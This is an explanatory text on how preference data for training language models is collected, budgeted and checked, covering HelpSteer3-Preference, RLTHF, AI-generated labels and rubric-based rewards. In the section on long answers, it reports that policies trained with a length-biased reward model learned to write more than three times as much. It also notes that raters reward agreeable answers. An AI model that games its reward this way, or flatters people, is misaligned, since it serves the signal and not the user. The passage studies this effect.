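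Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences between raters are smaller than they sound. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving a toxicity rating above some level, a man's chance is about 45%. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a white participant corresponds to about 59% for a Black participant. Participants also disagreed considerably within every group.

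The experiment supports keeping disagreement when the goal is to reduce toxicity as GPT-4o-mini measures it. Two experts checked 50 of its evaluations and agreed with 85%. But no one asked the groups whether they preferred the resulting models, so lower toxicity doesn't show that any way of handling disagreement served minorities better.

Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish each annotator's judgments when they release a dataset. NVIDIA now does this for HelpSteer2, after first releasing only averages. People who use such a dataset can choose whether to filter the judgments or take a majority vote, which they couldn't do with only a combined label because the individual judgments can't be recovered from it.

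## Collecting feedback at scale and paying for it: HelpSteer3-Preference

Asking several people about every pair of answers multiplies the cost of a dataset. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many pairs to cover, how many people to ask about each, and which judgments to leave to a machine. For HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions judged 40,476 pairs, with three to five people judging each one.

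### How NVIDIA collected the judgments

Wang and colleagues used prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. The coding and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users, and the rest came from WildChat, a larger and more recent collection. Two different models answered each prompt, drawn from seventeen that were popular in August 2024.

NVIDIA hired two companies, Scale AI and Translated, to recruit the annotators, and set stricter entry requirements for the specialized parts of the dataset.

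| Subset | Pairs | Company | Extra requirement | Where most annotators were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | US 57%, UK 17% |
| Science and math | 4,918 | Scale AI | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17% |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Software engineering experience | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7% |

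The annotators were spread across 77 countries, but 85% of those who worked on the general subset, which covers everyday English prompts, were in the US, the UK or Canada. Most of the geographic variety comes from the coding and multilingual subsets.

Following the guidelines, annotators first screened out some prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset has almost nothing on what people want from answers to such requests. They then rated and compared the two answers to each remaining prompt, much as for HelpSteer2-Preference, and explained each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. They could look up facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools.

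The guidelines also rank the qualities, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. The first answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The second gives the right date and city but names England. Annotators should prefer the first answer, although it contains more errors, because it answers the user's question correctly.

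For its first HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA required annotators to take a training course and pass preliminary assignments. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report removing annotators whose work was poor. They also filtered out disagreement, as they had for HelpSteer2-Preference, so the final kappa of 0.89 is mostly a result of the filtering.

### Two companies, two patterns of judgment

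Scale AI's annotators gave stronger judgments than Translated's, possibly because of their training or because the multilingual prompts were easier. The multilingual prompts date from before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker and users may have asked less of them, so the two answers to each prompt may have differed less in quality.

The age of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the coding prompts came from the same collection and still received strong judgments. NVIDIA would have to give both companies the same pairs to separate the two causes.

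The cause matters for training because the reward models used the scaled loss, which gives "better" twice the weight of "slightly better". If one company's annotators habitually choose stronger labels, their judgments get more weight even if their preferences are no stronger than anyone else's.

### More data, and a preference for long answers

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the dataset and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains an inserted error. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the easy tasks, while the wrong answer is in the hard tasks. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, math and code. All the models in the table started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

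| Training data | RM-Bench | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 91.0 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, English subsets | 79.9 | 92.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, all subsets | 78.5 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 68.9 |

Wang and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points over earlier reward models. The new data account for about half of it, because the older HelpSteer2-Preference data also give much better results with the newer starting model. Even that half requires a different reward model for each benchmark. The model trained on all four subsets beat the one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset less than a quarter of the size, by only 1.2 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other.

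The reward model trained on the multilingual subset scored best on RM-Bench, although that subset makes up only a fifth of the dataset and the benchmark is in English. It likely learned less of a bias toward long answers, since preferred answers in the multilingual subset were on average 4% longer than rejected ones, compared with 9% to 19% in the English subsets. When the correct and wrong answers were both short, the English and multilingual models each chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was padded, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%.

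Reinforcement learning greatly amplified the difference. The researchers trained Llama with each reward model and measured its answers to Arena-Hard's prompts:

| Reward model used in training | Arena-Hard score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| English | 87.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 69.8 | 2,946 |

A mild preference for longer answers in the data thus produced a policy that writes more than three times as much. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the policy trained with the English reward model also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues point out that beginners may find this useful and that others can skip it. But the Arena-Hard scores came from an AI judge, so they don't show that people would enjoy reading answers this long.

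### Why developers collect in rounds

The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference average 1,695 characters, so its annotators had rarely seen answers like the 10,000-character ones that the English reward model later scored highly. This is a practical reason to follow Lambert's advice and collect judgments on answers from the model in training. None of the 17 models that wrote NVIDIA's answers was a Llama model. A developer who collects feedback in rounds can show annotators the latest policy's answers, and they can mark down overlong ones before the policy writes more of them. Lambert gives the example of Llama 2, for which Meta collected preferences in 14 stages.

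A public dataset can't offer this, because its answers are fixed and everyone who uses it trains a different model. Developers who want judgments of their own model's answers usually buy them. Lambert describes a market where demand exceeds supply, so data companies favor customers with large budgets or well-known names. Buyers have to schedule work in high-demand fields such as math and coding weeks ahead. Some data companies have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which helps explain why so little of it is public.

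The buyer and seller then agree on detailed instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, this takes six weeks and costs about $500,000. The buyer uses the first batches to correct misunderstandings and discards more of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the training system isn't ready by then, the buyer still has to supply answers for annotators to judge, even though it has little confidence in the models producing them. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

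The reward model's accuracy is a poor measure of a batch's quality. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10% of pairs in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. As the share of swapped labels rose, its scores depended increasingly on answer length. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it still tended to score longer answers higher. Buyers therefore need a more direct check, such as the questions with known answers that OpenAI mixed into the work for PRM800K.

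### Feedback from ordinary users

Companies with popular chatbots can also collect preferences from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and lets the user pick the better one, and many applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. With these buttons, users rate one answer instead of comparing two, but methods such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization can train on those ratings directly. According to Lambert, some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models.

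These judgments cost almost nothing and cover the company's own model and the questions people really ask. But users have no guidelines and aren't paid to check facts or read to the end. Those who click may also differ from those who don't. Lambert shows two answers ChatGPT gave him that were so similar that OpenAI would have learned little from his choice.

Lambert lists several biases in preference data. People favor longer answers, familiar formatting and answers that agree with them, and the opening words influence their choice too much. He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers, since that person may reward agreement. A developer can give paid annotators prompts that someone else wrote, but users nearly always judge answers to their own prompts. This difference fits the earlier finding that people on the public website Arena preferred the more agreeable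 answer more often than Community Alignment's paid annotators did.

### What $100,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $100,000, annotators cost $30 an hour, and each comparison takes seven minutes, about as long as in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment with long answers. Each judgment then costs $3.50, and the budget buys about 28,600 of them. The developer can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few.

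If n people judge a pair and a share p of the population prefers the first answer, the standard error of the estimated share is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This is largest when opinion is evenly split, with p at 0.5:

| Judgments per prompt | Prompts | Standard error for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,600 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5,700 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2,860 | 0.16 |

Five judges are too few to show whether a particular pair is controversial. If opinion is evenly split, five judges will divide 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in 37.5% of cases, and ten judges will divide 8 to 2 or more unevenly in 11% of cases. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, the developer would need 100 judges per prompt and could afford only 286 prompts.

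For a reward model that represents average taste, it usually makes sense to collect one judgment per prompt, so that the budget covers more subjects. A developer who also wants to know how often people disagree could spend $80,000 on single judgments and $20,000 on groups of ten, which would yield about 22,900 prompts judged once and 570 judged ten times. The smaller set would give a reasonable estimate of how common disagreement is, though it can't settle every individual case.

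Collecting finer detail can add little to the cost when annotators are already reading closely. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, marking spans added 36 seconds to a comparison. That extra time would raise the price per judgment from $3.50 to $3.80 and reduce the number of judgments to about 26,300. Expertise costs far more, since the same budget would buy only 9,500 judgments if specialists charged $90 an hour.

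Discarding unreliable work can more than double the cost of usable annotations. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Dropping the unreliable workers raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 for local students. If a preference dataset lost the same share of its judgments, $100,000 would buy about 12,500 usable ones.

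Three to five judgments of each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost between $425,000 and $710,000 at $3.50 a judgment. The actual cost could be higher, because annotators also wrote explanations and many were specialists, or lower, because pay varied by country. Wang and colleagues don't report it, only that Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local cost of living, and that Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

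### Choosing pairs that teach more

One way to spend less is to skip comparisons with predictable results. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated judges comparing 100 items with known values. The judges were more likely to err when two items were close in value, and the paper tested how many comparisons different methods needed to recover the values.

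The usual method compares random pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model. The alternatives borrow from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. The best of them, Swiss InfoGain, estimates the chance p that one item beats another and chooses pairs whose result is hard to predict (high p(1 − p)). It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, about 86% fewer than random pairs, which needed more than 17,500 to do better.

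A chatbot developer is unlikely to save that much. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item is compared about 50 times. In most preference datasets, an answer is compared with only one to three others, all to the same prompt, so there is no tournament to organize. The method also works in rounds, and annotators must finish one before starting the next.

Choosing pairs by p(1 − p) alone would also favor near-identical answers, whose winner is unpredictable but which teach a reward model almost nothing.

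*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of comparisons by choosing answers that differ. In that study, 65 models answered each Chinese prompt, which makes 2,080 possible pairs per prompt. A program sorted the 65 answers into five groups by meaning, and the researchers kept one from each group. That left ten pairs and preserved much of the variety.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

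A developer can also have an AI model label everything and ask people only about the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. If it puts GPT-4o's choice far ahead, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If it puts the choice only slightly ahead, or behind, the label is doubtful.
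3. People judge some of the doubtful pairs. The method reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the pattern without asking anyone.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, which count several times over, and from the AI labels that seem reliable. The process then repeats.

They tested this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. With human labels for only 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. They also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning:

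| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In the budget example, 7% of 28,600 pairs is about 2,000, so the human labels would cost $7,000 instead of $100,000.

The human labels were not enough by themselves. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy reached 87.7% after five rounds, but only 75.8% when the human labels counted once and the doubtful AI labels stayed in the training data. The lower figure was about the same as with no human labels.

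The accuracy figures need some caution because they are well above the 63% to 77% at which annotators agreed in early RLHF projects. The labels used as the standard were therefore probably more regular than fresh judgments from individuals would be. Xu and colleagues say their method beat all-human labels because it removed noise and bias. But a pair may also depart from the general pattern because a minority has different tastes, and this method would tend to remove those preferences too.

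### What AI labels lose

AI labels are so cheap that price hardly limits how many can be collected. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label costs $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a human, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $0.001 for an AI and $0.083 for a human to decide whether a TikTok comment is hate speech, which is a quicker task than comparing two long answers.

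Jin and colleagues asked three doctoral students and six AI models to judge 300 pairs. The students agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time, and the models agreed with the students 74% to 90% of the time. By this measure, an AI model can replace one of the students. But the models agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time, so asking five of them is much less informative than asking five people, and a panel of AI judges won't show how people's opinions differ.

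The Manning edition of Lambert's book gives a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. If nine annotators each pick the correct answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if an AI judge consistently prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, asking it nine times doesn't correct the mistake.

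A developer can measure such a bias by having people and the AI judge the same small set of pairs. If people prefer bulleted lists in 55% of those pairs and the AI prefers them in 70%, the developer can correct the AI's other labels by about 15 points. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for preference training that works better than mixing human and AI labels.

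In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that the quality of labels matters more than their number. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, many with AI labels. Adding 12 million of these unchecked pairs to the training data didn't improve on their starting model. In a smaller test, having AI models check the added pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

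What the human annotators had to work with made a large difference:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No human checking (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of what the prompt calls for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

Having people simply read two answers and choose one added 0.4 points, which could be due to chance, since the sets of pairs used in this test could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own. Most of the benefit came from checking, partly because several of the benchmarks reward factual correctness and few measure taste. Liu and colleagues allowed AI assistants, provided that a person made the final decision, while NVIDIA prohibited them.

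AI models then labeled similar pairs, with human-checked examples in the prompt, bringing the total kept to 26 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People took part only in the first stage, which yielded about 1 million pairs.

### Written criteria instead of comparisons

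Another option is to have a model write down what a good answer needs. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used no human preference labels. For each prompt, GPT-5 wrote a list of weighted criteria before seeing any answers. Another model then judged whether an answer met each criterion (1), partly met it (0.5) or didn't meet it (0). Programs checked exact requirements such as a word limit, and a model also gave the whole answer a score from 0 to 10. The reward combines the three:

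reward = (criteria + exact checks + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the overall score. In the Berlin Wall example, suppose the user also asks for fewer than 150 words. The criteria might be giving the right year (weight 3), using words a ten-year-old knows (weight 2) and explaining why the wall existed (weight 1).

| | Right year | Simple words | Explains the wall | Criteria score | Word limit | Overall | Reward (α = 1) |
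|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate but dry | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| B: lively, wrong year | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

A wins even though B has the higher overall score. Weng and colleagues keep the overall score because judging criteria one at a time can miss how the parts of an answer work together, especially when both answers are good.

Qwen3.5-35B scored 80.0 on RewardBench 2 and 87.5 on RM-Bench when it judged without criteria. The full method raised these scores to 85.1 and 91.1. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs had similar scores of 84.1 and 92.8. Training four policies with the full method's reward raised their average scores on writing and instruction-following tests by 5 to 9 points.

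Even without criteria, this 2026 model scored higher on RM-Bench than NVIDIA's best conventional reward model from the year before, which scored 82.4. RM-Bench tests whether a model can distinguish correct answers from subtly wrong ones, and for that task a developer may now get more from a newer general model than from tens of thousands of human comparisons. The same reasoning doesn't extend to taste, because GPT-5 chose the criteria and they reflect a model's prediction of what people want. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, people rated the criteria and added their own, which costs more but shows where they disagree.

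### What laboratories do in 2026

Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as an advantage over competitors. People are also still needed to create benchmarks and establish correct answers. According to Lambert, much of the other spending on human data now goes to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do.

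The laboratories publish little about how they balance human and AI feedback, but their hiring and technical reports give some indication. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models to do it. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that written criteria and AI judges now matter in large-scale training.

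Academic studies may also underestimate what human labels add. Many use an AI judge to score the trained models, as Xu and colleagues did, and AI judges agree with each other more than with people. A model trained on AI labels may therefore score well partly because the judge shares the biases of the AI that produced those labels.
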